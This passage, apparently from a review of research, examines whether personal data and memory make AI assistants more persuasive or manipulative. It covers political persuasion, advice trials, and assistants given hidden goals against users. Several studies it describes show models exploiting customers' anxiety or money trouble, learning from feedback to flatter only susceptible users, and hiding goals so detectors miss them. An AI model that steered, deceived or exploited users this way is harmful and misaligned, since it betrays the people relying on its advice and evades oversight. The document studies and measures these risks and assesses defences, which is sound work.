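People may like a message without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy during conversations about charity, but had no consistent effect on what they donated. The early studies based on ratings may have measured how appealing personalized messages are, while the later ones may have measured how much those messages change opinions.

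Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic details. Age and education may be poor guides to which argument will convince someone, and *Personalized to Persuade* cites the view that personalization needs richer information, such as personality traits or moral values. A lack of such information could explain some of the null results. But the *Science* study gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which seem more useful than a personality score, and still found only a small effect.

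Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage in personalizing single texts. Personal data should matter more there than in a conversation, because the writer has only data collected beforehand, while a model in a conversation can learn about the listener by talking to them. In the *Science* study, conversation itself made more difference than personalization. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 2.9 points more effective than a 200-word message.

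Personalization may help less in political persuasion than in sales because there is less to tailor. A seller who knows a customer's needs can offer a more suitable product, as in the experiment on sellers' product texts. A political persuader defends the same position whoever the listener is, and can change only the argument. If the same facts convince most people, tailoring the argument adds little. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested personalization on both consumer and political topics with the same models and the same measure of success. Everyday advice, covered in a later section, may be closer to the consumer case.

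### What a gain of half a point means for millions of people

Suppose ten million people discuss a policy with an AI, and their opinions are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, with 100,000 people per point. A generic conversation shifts opinions by 8.5 points. If everyone moves by the same amount, about 850,000 people cross the midpoint from opposing the policy to supporting it. Personal data adds 0.43 points, which brings about 43,000 more people across.

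In a close referendum, 43,000 votes could be decisive. The data would cost a campaign little if it already had a file on each voter. But several things would reduce the number:

- In the *Science* study, 36 to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the gain from personal data fades at the same rate, about 15,000 to 18,000 of the 43,000 people would still be on the other side.
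- The participants were paid to take part. Far fewer people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a campaign's chatbot.
- Changing an opinion about a policy does not always change a vote.
- The other side can use personal data too, and the two gains might partly cancel out.

The generic conversation accounts for about 95% of the total shift in this example. A rule that banned campaigns from using personal data but allowed persuasive chatbots would leave most of the effect in place.

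### Why the average says little about one person

The same half a point is small compared with how much individual listeners vary. The standard errors in the *Science* study imply that people who started with the same opinion typically ended up about 16 points above or below their group's average. If one such person talked to a model with personal data and another talked to a model without it, the first would end up closer to the model's position about 50.8% of the time, assuming the final ratings follow a bell curve. With no effect from personal data, the figure would be 50%.

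That calculation assumes that personal data helps equally with everyone. The average would be the same if it moved one person in 20 by 8.6 points and had no effect on the other 19. An attacker who could recognize that one person in advance would gain much more than the average suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that people differ little in how they respond to messages, but an average alone cannot rule out a small group who are unusually easy to influence.

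Personal data might also help a persuader decide whom to approach, even if it hardly improves the argument. With the most persuasive combination in the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed moved by 26.1 points, compared with 15.9 for participants as a whole. They had more room to move, but a campaign that wants to change minds would still gain more from reaching them than from talking to people who already agree. The experiments assigned listeners to models at random, so they did not measure the benefit of choosing whom to approach.

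## Advice from assistants that know the user

Personal information could matter more when an assistant gives advice than when a chatbot argues about politics. Political chatbots have to change opinions that people already hold, whereas people who ask for advice often haven't made up their minds and want an answer. An adviser, like a seller, can also tailor the recommendation as well as the argument. Researchers have tested whether people trust an assistant more, follow its advice more often or tell it more about themselves when it has personal details about them.

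### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues compared two sources of personal information in a five-day trial with 992 people. Before the trial, all participants filled in a long survey about their personality, politics, values, goals and recent life events. They then talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

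The memory group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, the survey group's received a profile based on the survey, and the control group's received neither. Both personalized chatbots had instructions to use the details subtly and not to reveal that they had them.

After the last conversation, participants took a test of over-reliance on AI. They had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for uses that were physically possible. They could copy from 20 AI suggestions, but nobody told them that ten were impossible. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so the test measures whether five days with a personalized chatbot made people less critical of AI in an unrelated task, not whether tailored advice is harder to resist. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. For example, a magnetized paperclip can replace a compass needle.

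The table shows how the two personalized groups differed from the control group. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Memory group | Survey group |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (seven-point scale) | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.48* | +0.28 |
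| Regret about sharing information (seven-point scale) | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Would act on today's advice, first day (seven-point scale) | −0.34* | −0.39* |

Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions. Participants noticed the personalization, since both groups rated their chatbot as much more personalized than the control group did.

On average, the memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group. The effect size was *d* = 0.17, which means the group averages differed by 0.17 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. With an effect this size, a random member of the memory group would accept more plausible suggestions than a random member of the control group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

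Even this small difference is uncertain. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. They also made many other comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, and did not correct for this. It was also sensible for participants to accept a plausible suggestion, because they expected to be paid for it.

Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of *d* = 0.30 or more, so it could have missed smaller ones. Among the outcomes they had committed in advance to testing, only one difference between a personalized group and the control group remained significant after correction. The survey group was more comfortable than the control group asking human experts for advice, which is the opposite of growing dependence on AI.

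### Why people were less willing to take advice on the first day

After each session, participants rated how much they agreed that they would do what the chatbot had just advised. On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to act on the advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have built any rapport.

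That could explain the result in the survey group but not in the memory group. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to summarize, so it had no more information about its users than the control group's chatbot did.

But the personalized and control chatbots had different instructions. The instructions for both personalized groups described the user's personal context as available and called for very few generic answers. They also included directions to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophizing, which are not in the published control instructions. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that these differences may have caused the first-day gap.

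The memory group's first day was therefore an accidental control, because the assistant had instructions to personalize but no personal information. Willingness to act on advice fell almost as much that day (0.34 points) as in the survey group (0.39 points), so the instructions alone could account for most of the effect in both groups.

Willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose over the five days in every group. The survey group partly caught up with the control group, but the published estimates imply that it was still about 0.2 points behind on the last day. The memory group was still nearly 0.3 points behind. Its chatbot learned more about participants every day, but their willingness did not grow significantly faster than in the control group, so memory itself had no clear effect on this measure.

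### How often people acted on the advice

People's stated intentions right after a conversation may differ from what they do later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again after two to three weeks. The 2,302 participants, all in the UK, each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, the model had their demographic details, questionnaire answers and some background on the problem.

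Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% later reported following the model's advice. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information and 73.6% when it did not, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 8). The researchers also varied how much the model's instructions emphasized safety and practical steps, but neither reliably changed the rate.

The personalized conversations did not contain more advice. Luettgau and colleagues think the model used personal information to give advice that suited people's situations and was easier to carry out. If so, some of the 4.1 points reflect better advice rather than undue influence. People whose model had personal information also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than the others.

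The researchers caution that 4.1 points may be a lower bound, because a consumer assistant can draw on far more information, from tens or hundreds of conversations. But the study relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and they may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### An assistant that argued against experts

In both of these trials, the assistant was trying to help. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tested one that argued for one side. They invented a city that was planning a flood barrier, so that nobody would have an opinion beforehand, and analyzed the responses of 407 people in the UK. The experiment had four steps:

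1. Participants gave their occupation or field of study and their hobbies.
2. They read an assessment by experts, who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.
3. They questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.
4. They made the decision again and gave a new confidence rating.

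The assistant had four versions, which all used the same prewritten arguments. The personalized versions said they would explain the matter in terms of the participant's background, then used analogies and vocabulary from that person's work or hobbies. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis.

| Version of the assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving the budget to rejecting it |
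|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalized | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, personalized | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, not personalized | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, personalized | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The neutral version without personalization reduced confidence in the experts the most. Personalizing that version made it 7.6 points less persuasive after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.2). Personalizing the warm version seemed to make it more persuasive, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

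Averaged over both tones, personalization changed the assistant's effect by −1.7 points (−6.4 to 2.9). An average benefit of more than about 3 points is therefore unlikely, but the experiment doesn't show that personalization usually backfires.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds diluted the argument. These references made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Their explanation fits the finding on political persuasion that conversations with more factual claims tend to change more minds. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of length and personalization. Tailoring may also have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

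The personalization was unusually obvious, since the assistant mentioned it in every answer and the consent form had already disclosed it. A manipulative assistant would have good reason to be more discreet. But personalization also had little effect in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, where the chatbots were discreet about it.

Neither personalization nor warmth significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. Participants who considered it honest and unbiased were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, so some people may have rated the assistant highly because it had already convinced them.

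### Why high reliance leaves less for personal information to add

Most people who had approved the flood-barrier budget rejected it after talking to the assistant (57% overall), whichever version they saw. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are likely to defer to an AI assistant over experts even without personalization.

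The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people do this. The assistant spoke after the experts, who could not reply, and each of its answers ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. Some people might have switched anyway, but the experiment could not measure this because no group made the decision twice without talking to an assistant. The city was imaginary, so a wrong choice had no consequences for participants.

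Luettgau and colleagues' trial is better evidence of reliance, because people reported acting on advice about their own lives. When the model had no personal information, 73.6% of people reported following its advice. Giving it personal information raised that share by 4.1 percentage points. The gain is small compared with the total, but it is not negligible as a share of the 26.4% who would otherwise have ignored the advice, at about one person in six.

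Limited room for more persuasion can't be the whole explanation, though. In the flood-barrier experiment, 40% of those who first approved the budget still approved it after talking to the neutral assistant without personalization. A more persuasive assistant could have changed many of their minds, but the personalized versions did no better.

Personalization may make more difference when the advice is bad. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the model rarely gave potentially harmful answers, and a filter replaced any it did give before participants saw them, so people had little reason to reject the advice. Fewer people would probably follow a generic recommendation for an overpriced hotel, and a personal detail that made the hotel seem suitable could persuade more of them.

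The researchers found no clear link between how much was at stake and how often participants followed advice. Participants followed even the advice that a model had rated as high-stakes more than 60% of the time. But high-stakes advice can still be good advice, so this does not show how people would respond to an assistant that worked against them.

### A month with a chatbot that remembers

Five days may be too short for memory to affect a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest it started fresh each time. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it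 friendlier or more distant.

When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, people who had the version with memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without it. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on people's emotional or social health.

Memory did have two small effects. It moved people's view of the chatbot 3.0 points towards friend on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and it made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. A friendly manner had a much larger effect than memory, moving ratings 14.5 points closer to friend than a distant manner did.

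Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated its personalization 13.2 points higher than those with a distant version did. An assistant can therefore seem to know its user without having any personal information, which may be one reason real memory added so little.

### Memory and what people reveal

Memory could also increase the risk to users by leading them to share more. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count how often participants mentioned feelings, opinions, personal experiences and facts about themselves. These disclosures became more frequent over the five days in every group, but they increased faster in the memory group.

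Averaged over the trial, the memory group made about 10% more disclosures than the control group. According to the published estimates, the gap was about 4% on the first day, when the chatbot had no memories, and about 15% on the fifth. We would expect this pattern if the memories themselves encouraged people to share more. The evidence is tentative, because the widening gap came from an exploratory analysis and the average difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction.

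The additional disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. Many may have been harmless, since a preference for red wine counted the same as a painful memory. But the memory group did not describe its conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did, so people may not notice they are sharing more.

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study, in which 24 students talked to a voice assistant with memory in ten daily sessions. Students who felt better remembered and understood in one session were more comfortable sharing personal matters in the next. However, students who already felt familiar with the assistant and enjoyed talking to it were also more likely to feel remembered, so a good relationship could explain both the feeling of being remembered and the comfort with sharing.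 The study had no comparison group using an assistant without memory.

People share a lot even with an assistant that has no memory. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot. Comfort was 6.7 points higher among people assigned emotional topics than among those assigned political ones.

For security, the fact that the assistant keeps the information probably matters more than the additional sharing. The memory group revealed only about 10% more than the control group, but a summary of their earlier conversations was available to the chatbot in every later session, whereas what the control group said was gone from its context the next day. Anyone who took control of an assistant with this kind of memory in July could use what its user had said in March, including things the user had forgotten mentioning.

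### What paid trials with honest advisers leave out

Paying participants to return makes the effect of memory on disclosure hard to judge. Akbulut and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all five sessions, and Kirk and colleagues paid one for each completed week, so people had a reason to return whether or not they liked the chatbot. Outside a trial, memory might lead people to use an assistant more often or stay with it for years, which these trials could not measure. That would give the assistant far more information about them than a few additional disclosures per conversation.

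The assigned topics may also have made the groups more alike. Akbulut and colleagues asked all participants to discuss their relationships, so even the control group had to talk about personal matters. People using a general assistant can choose whether to mention a breakup while planning a trip, and memory might affect that choice more than it affects what they say about an assigned topic. But people may be less open with a company's product than with researchers who promise confidentiality.

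The trials also can't show what happens when an adviser is dishonest. Nobody in Akbulut and colleagues' trial tried to mislead participants about their relationships, and the impossible paperclip uses were not tailored to anyone. In the flood-barrier experiment, the assistant had an undisclosed instruction to argue against the experts, but it knew only participants' work and hobbies, and neither position was correct. To measure the danger from a compromised assistant, a trial would need advisers instructed to work against their users, a choice with a clearly worse option, and a comparison of advisers that do and don't know the user.

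## Assistants with a hidden goal and knowledge of the user

An outsider can compromise an agent by planting a false memory, but researchers usually write a hidden goal into an assistant's instructions, as the company running it could. They then measure how the assistant affects people's choices or beliefs. The flood-barrier experiment was a mild example, but other experiments have given assistants goals clearly against the user's interests.

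### Advisers that worked against their users

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical decisions with an assistant's help. Some made financial decisions, such as which product to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each group had three scenarios, each with one option that was good for the person and three that were harmful. The harmful products did not exist, were excessive or made the buyer dependent on them. The harmful ways of handling a conflict were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant.

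The assistant had three versions. One tried to help, one had a hidden goal, and one had both a hidden goal and a set of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt and urgency.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (financial) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
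| Switched to the best option (financial) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option (emotional) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the assistant helpful (financial) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful (emotional) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The hidden goal raised the share of harmful switches by 29 to 33 percentage points, yet most participants found the assistant helpful. The share of harmful financial switches with the neutral assistant is 35.8% in the abstract but 28.3% in the results section, and the paper's effect sizes fit the lower figure.

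The tactics did not lead to more harmful switches. Among people making financial decisions, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal. The tactics may have made the assistant's motive easier to notice, but with about 39 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

The decisions were hypothetical, so participants risked none of their own money. The experiment varied only the assistant's goal and tactics, so it can't show whether knowing more about the user would have made the assistant more effective.

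### What a five- to eightfold rise in odds means

A later version of the study, published in *PNAS* as *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that a hidden goal raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

In the 2025 version, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of emotional decisions with the neutral assistant and 42.3% with the hidden-goal assistant, a 3.3-fold increase. The odds ratio is higher, at 5, because it compares the odds of a harmful switch, which rose from about 0.15 (12.8/87.2) to about 0.73 (42.3/57.7).

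The same odds ratio can correspond to different changes in percentage, depending on the starting rate:

| Rate with the neutral assistant | Rate if the odds rise fivefold | Rate if the odds rise eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 42% | 54% |
| 28.3% | 66% | 76% |

Odds ratios calculated from the rates in the 2025 version are 3.7 to 5.0, somewhat lower than the published ones. This may be because statistical models that account for several decisions by the same person tend to produce larger odds ratios than raw percentages do.

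### Whether a profile made the assistant more persuasive

The experiment that best separates the effect of a harmful goal from the effect of personal information is by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants picked an everyday question about education or career, money, privacy, health or relationships. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, personality, moral values and life goals.
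2. They rated their belief in a statement related to the assistant's hidden goal, from 0 to 100.
3. They exchanged 5 to 10 messages with an assistant based on GPT-4o.
4. They rated the statement again.

The harmful goals included making the user emotionally reliant on the assistant, normalizing overwork and encouraging spending. Each had a beneficial counterpart, such as encouraging the user to seek support from other people. A third kind of assistant had no hidden goal and gave balanced advice. Three of the six versions received the participant's profile and initial belief. The table shows the average change in belief for each version, where positive numbers mean movement towards the hidden goal.

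| Assistant's goal | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +10.4 points | +9.7 points |
| Beneficial | −0.4 points | −2.8 points |
| None | −0.5 points | +3.5 points |

The profile added 0.7 points to the effect of a harmful goal, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 5 points, calculated from the published figures. This gain is indistinguishable from zero. The profile therefore did not come close to doubling the effect, but the study could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points. It was far too small to detect an effect as small as the 0.43 points found in the largest study of political persuasion.

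The possible effect of personalization is slightly larger when assistants with a harmful goal are compared with the neutral ones, which had no goal. Positive numbers for the neutral assistants probably mean movement towards the harmful belief. If so, a harmful goal moved beliefs 10.9 points further than neutral advice when the assistant had a profile of the user, and 6.3 points further when it did not. The 4.6-point difference could still be due to chance.

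The instructions may have affected the comparison in both directions. The assistants without a profile were told to keep their answers generic and not use what they knew about the user, which handicapped them. Those with a profile had to use it, but could not mention having it or bring up a trait that the user had not mentioned in the conversation. In a small sample of conversations with a hidden goal, human raters still scored personalization at 3.8 out of 5 with a profile and 2.0 without, so the two kinds of assistant behaved differently.

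Shen and colleagues suggest that language models already persuade well enough that a profile adds little on average, though they note that an average can hide differences between people. To test whether a profile helps predict who will change their mind, they had four models estimate each participant's final rating from the conversation. Adding the profile clearly improved only one model's estimates. However, all these estimates used the conversation itself, and an attacker would want to make the prediction before it started.

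Assistants with harmful goals changed participants' beliefs much more than assistants with beneficial goals did. Shen and colleagues think this is because many participants already agreed with the beneficial position and had less room to move toward it. If so, the difference comes more from participants' starting views than from harmful advice being more persuasive.

The personalization result appears in the first version of the paper, from March 2026. A later version omits it.

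### Using a customer's troubles as a selling point

A single fact that reveals a user's weakness may matter more than a full profile. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants on company websites would exploit such a fact. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had no hidden goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller amount.

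The customers were synthetic, and each sent one message. The researchers measured the assistants' behavior as follows:

1. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and asked every model repeatedly which option it recommended.
2. When a model clearly preferred one option, they made the other one the company's goal.
3. They added one sentence about the customer's situation to the message. A matching message stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue.
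4. Fifteen models replied, both without a goal and under several kinds of instruction to pursue one. This produced 619,600 replies.
5. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the company's option and whether it exploited the customer's situation, meaning that it used the situation as a reason or as pressure. When both models agreed, their labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time in a sample of 252 replies.

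The nine open models pushed the company's option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and 54.1% with a plain instruction to sell it. This alone doesn't show that the models targeted vulnerable people, since they might push the option on everyone. The researchers therefore calculated a targeting effect, *τ*:

*τ* = (*V*<sub>goal</sub> − *V*<sub>none</sub>) − (*C*<sub>goal</sub> − *C*<sub>none</sub>)

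Here *V* is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that exploit their situation, and *C* is the same share for the matching customers. Suppose giving the assistant a goal raises exploitation from 2% to 30% for anxious customers and from 2% to 23% for calm ones. The increases are 28 and 21 points, so *τ* is 7 points.

The table shows the effects in percentage points. The stronger instruction promised the model a high score if the customer chose the company's option, and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

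| Customer's situation | Open models, plain instruction | Open models, stronger instruction | Closed models, plain instruction | Closed models, stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | +6.7 | +11.6 | +8.7 | +11.9 |
| Short of money | +10.4 | +15.8 | +9.0 | +10.8 |
| Knows little about the subject | −3.4 | −8.4 | −6.8 | −8.2 |
| Has nobody to ask | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The assistants targeted anxiety and money trouble but not loneliness or ignorance. They exploited a customer's knowledge of a subject more often than a lack of it. Some replies were dangerous. For example, a Google model whose goal was to keep a customer at home after a head injury cited the customer's anxiety as a reason to rest there instead of going to an emergency room.

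Results differed widely between models. With the plain instruction, the newest Gemini model had targeting effects of 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for money trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini often pushed the company's option, but it exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited the matching customers. GPT-6.1-sol followed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. Developers can evidently train models to resist such goals, but newer models don't always resist them.

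This experiment compares customers who reveal a weakness with customers who reveal a strength. Because both reveal something about themselves, it does not measure the effect of personalization, which would mean comparing an assistant that has personal information with one that has none. An assistant with memory could know about money trouble from an earlier conversation, but Jiang and colleagues did not test stored information. They also did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

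### How user feedback can teach a model to manipulate

An assistant can also learn to target vulnerable users without an attacker or instructions from a company. Jiang and colleagues cite *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), in which models trained to earn favorable feedback from simulated users learned to target those most open to manipulation. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) adds that such a model may answer most people properly while subtly steering those who seem vulnerable.

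A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10 of 100 users are easily flattered. Honest advice earns approval from 70% of all users. Flattery earns approval from 90% of the ten, but only 40% of the other ninety, who find it irritating. A model could follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Approvals from the 10 | Approvals from the 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 7 | 63 | 70 |
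| Flattery for everyone | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Flattery for the 10, honest advice for the 90 | 9 | 63 | 72 |

Training on approval favors the selective policy because it gets the most approval, even though nobody asked for manipulation. A test with typical users could easily miss the manipulation, because the policy gives 90 of the 100 users honest advice.

To follow that policy, a model needs signs of which users are susceptible. Stored notes could supply them, since assistants' memories often record people's wishes and states of mind. Memory might therefore make this kind of targeting easier, but this is an inference and has not been measured.

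### Why manipulative behavior does not predict success

Counting a model's manipulative replies is much easier than testing its effect on people, but the count may be a poor guide to harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the five-day trial of relationship advice, had 10,101 participants. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

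A model's tendency to manipulate is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its success is how much people's beliefs or choices change compared with a control group. A model that uses guilt in every reply scores high on tendency, but people may notice and resist. Another model might succeed without any obvious tactic by leaving out a product's main drawback. Sabour and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since the assistant with a set of tactics did no more harm than the one with only a goal.

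The targeting effects for anxious and cash-strapped customers therefore measure the assistant's tendency to target them. An effect of 10 points does not mean that 10% more of these customers would make a bad choice. The increase could be smaller if they saw through the appeal, or larger if they were unusually likely to accept it. Measuring it would require a trial with real people who differ in anxiety and financial strain, and the trial would need careful safeguards. Sabour and colleagues, for instance, excluded people whose health conditions might have made them vulnerable to distress.

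### An assistant that remembers what worked

The profile in *The Hidden Puppet Master* came from a questionnaire. An assistant that talks to the same person for years could collect something more useful to a manipulator, namely a record of which arguments that person accepted. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built such a memory for a system that sells car insurance. It works in three stages:

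1. After each renewal conversation, the system saves a summary, estimates of the customer's trust and price sensitivity, the apparent effect of each kind of appeal, and the concessions that helped to close the deal.
2. For each turn in most of the earlier conversations, the system drafts three possible replies. GPT-5 picks the most persuasive one and explains why it suits this customer.
3. In a new conversation, the system retrieves relevant memories and eight of these explanations and adds them to the model's prompt. The model itself needs no retraining.

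The customers were 60 invented personas, each with at least one conversation a year over more than ten years. A language model played them, although people wrote some of their lines and checked the conversations. Three annotators compared some of the system's replies with those of other systems, but the study did not test whether the system persuaded any real customers.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the replies for persuasive appeal on a scale from 1 to 5:

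| Model writing the replies | No memory | Best other memory method | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.10 |
| GLM-5.1, a stronger model | 3.52 | 4.68 | 4.74 |

Memory seems to make the replies more persuasive, at least as rated by Gemini. The specialized record of what worked adds much less when the comparison system also has a good memory, and only 0.06 points with the stronger model.

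Kirti and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time. Removing any single part lowered the smaller model's score from 4.10 to between 2.24 and 2.57. They conclude that every part is essential, but those scores are well below the 3.25 the same model scored with no memory at all. Removing a part seems to have disrupted the system in some other way, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much that part contributes.

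The explanations record what GPT-5 considered persuasive for a persona, not whether the persona accepted the offer, so they are also less like experience than the paper's description suggests. A real assistant could observe which recommendations its user followed, and this might make its record far more useful. Whether such a record would help it persuade real people is unknown.

### Warning users during the conversation

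One proposed remedy is to show users how an assistant is trying to influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests an interface for this. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explains the display. Labels under suspicious replies then classify the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, the tactic explained and the hidden goal identified. A summary tracks the tactics and goals throughout the conversation.

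In the trial, 488 participants in the United States each asked for advice from a version of the harmful assistant from *The Hidden Puppet Master*. This version was rebuilt on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had no profile of the user. Participants sent at least seven messages and rated their belief in a harmful statement before and after the conversation.

| Measure | Without disclosures (250 people) | With disclosures (238 people) |
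|---|---|---|
| Initial belief (0–100) | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Change towards the assistant's goal | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Trust in its good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Perceived bias of its advice (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The disclosures reduced the change in belief by 12 points, or 78%. After adjustment for the topic, the 95% confidence interval was 7.9 to 16.3 points. This reduction is much larger than any effect of personalization in the experiments on belief change. Telling people that an assistant has a goal may protect them more than withholding their profile from it, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

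The trial tested the whole interface at once, so it can't show which part produced the effect. A simple warning that the chatbot had a harmful goal might have worked almost as well. Participants who saw such a warning may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist, and adjusted their ratings to match.

Nobody in the trial used the interface with an honest assistant. A warning that makes people distrust manipulative advice could also make them reject good advice, particularly if the warning is sometimes wrong. The eight topics were the ones on which beliefs had moved most in the earlier study, so the reduction in points could be smaller on other topics.

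Even with the disclosures, participants continued the conversation without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the content of the advice in 28.4% of messages and the assistant's motives in only 4.6%. Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the assistant's goal, but people who already found the advice convincing would also have had less reason to resist.

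### Detecting manipulation without the assistant's cooperation

The interface depended on information that a compromised agent would not normally provide. Before each reply, the assistant had to record its hidden goal and the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed this plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled 100 replies, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs.

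Jiang and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. They trained small language models to tell whether a reply that pushes an option exploits the customer's situation to do so. These models were right 79% of the time when they saw only the reply and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. General-purpose language models not trained for the task averaged at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

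Half the replies in these tests were exploitative. In ordinary use exploitation would be rarer, and false alarms would matter more. The researchers also screened a set in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative. One of the better detectors caught 67% of these, and 65% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would produce about 67 correct alarms and 350 false ones per 10,000 replies, so about five in six alarms would be wrong.

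Srivastav and colleagues found the same problem with ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial and emotional manipulation. Unless false alarms are extremely rare, a detector either overwhelms the people who check its warnings or misses the few cases that matter. More capable detector models did not solve the problem.

Showing who is responsible is harder still. When the instructions told assistants to hide their goal and sound neutral, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model itself. For the closed models, if the detector scored one push that came from the instructions and one that didn't, it scored the first higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on several kinds of instruction, including instructions to hide the goal, raised this to 84%. Detectors were also less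 accurate on vulnerabilities missing from their training.

Memory can also make exploitative replies harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues kept each reply the same but replaced the customer's sentence with its opposite, so that the reply counted as exploitative in one case and not in the other. A detector given only the reply could do no better than guess, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time. When an assistant uses something its user mentioned months ago, the relevant sentence is in the assistant's memory, not the current conversation. A detector might therefore need access to that memory too, which would expose the user's information to another system that is supposed to protect it.
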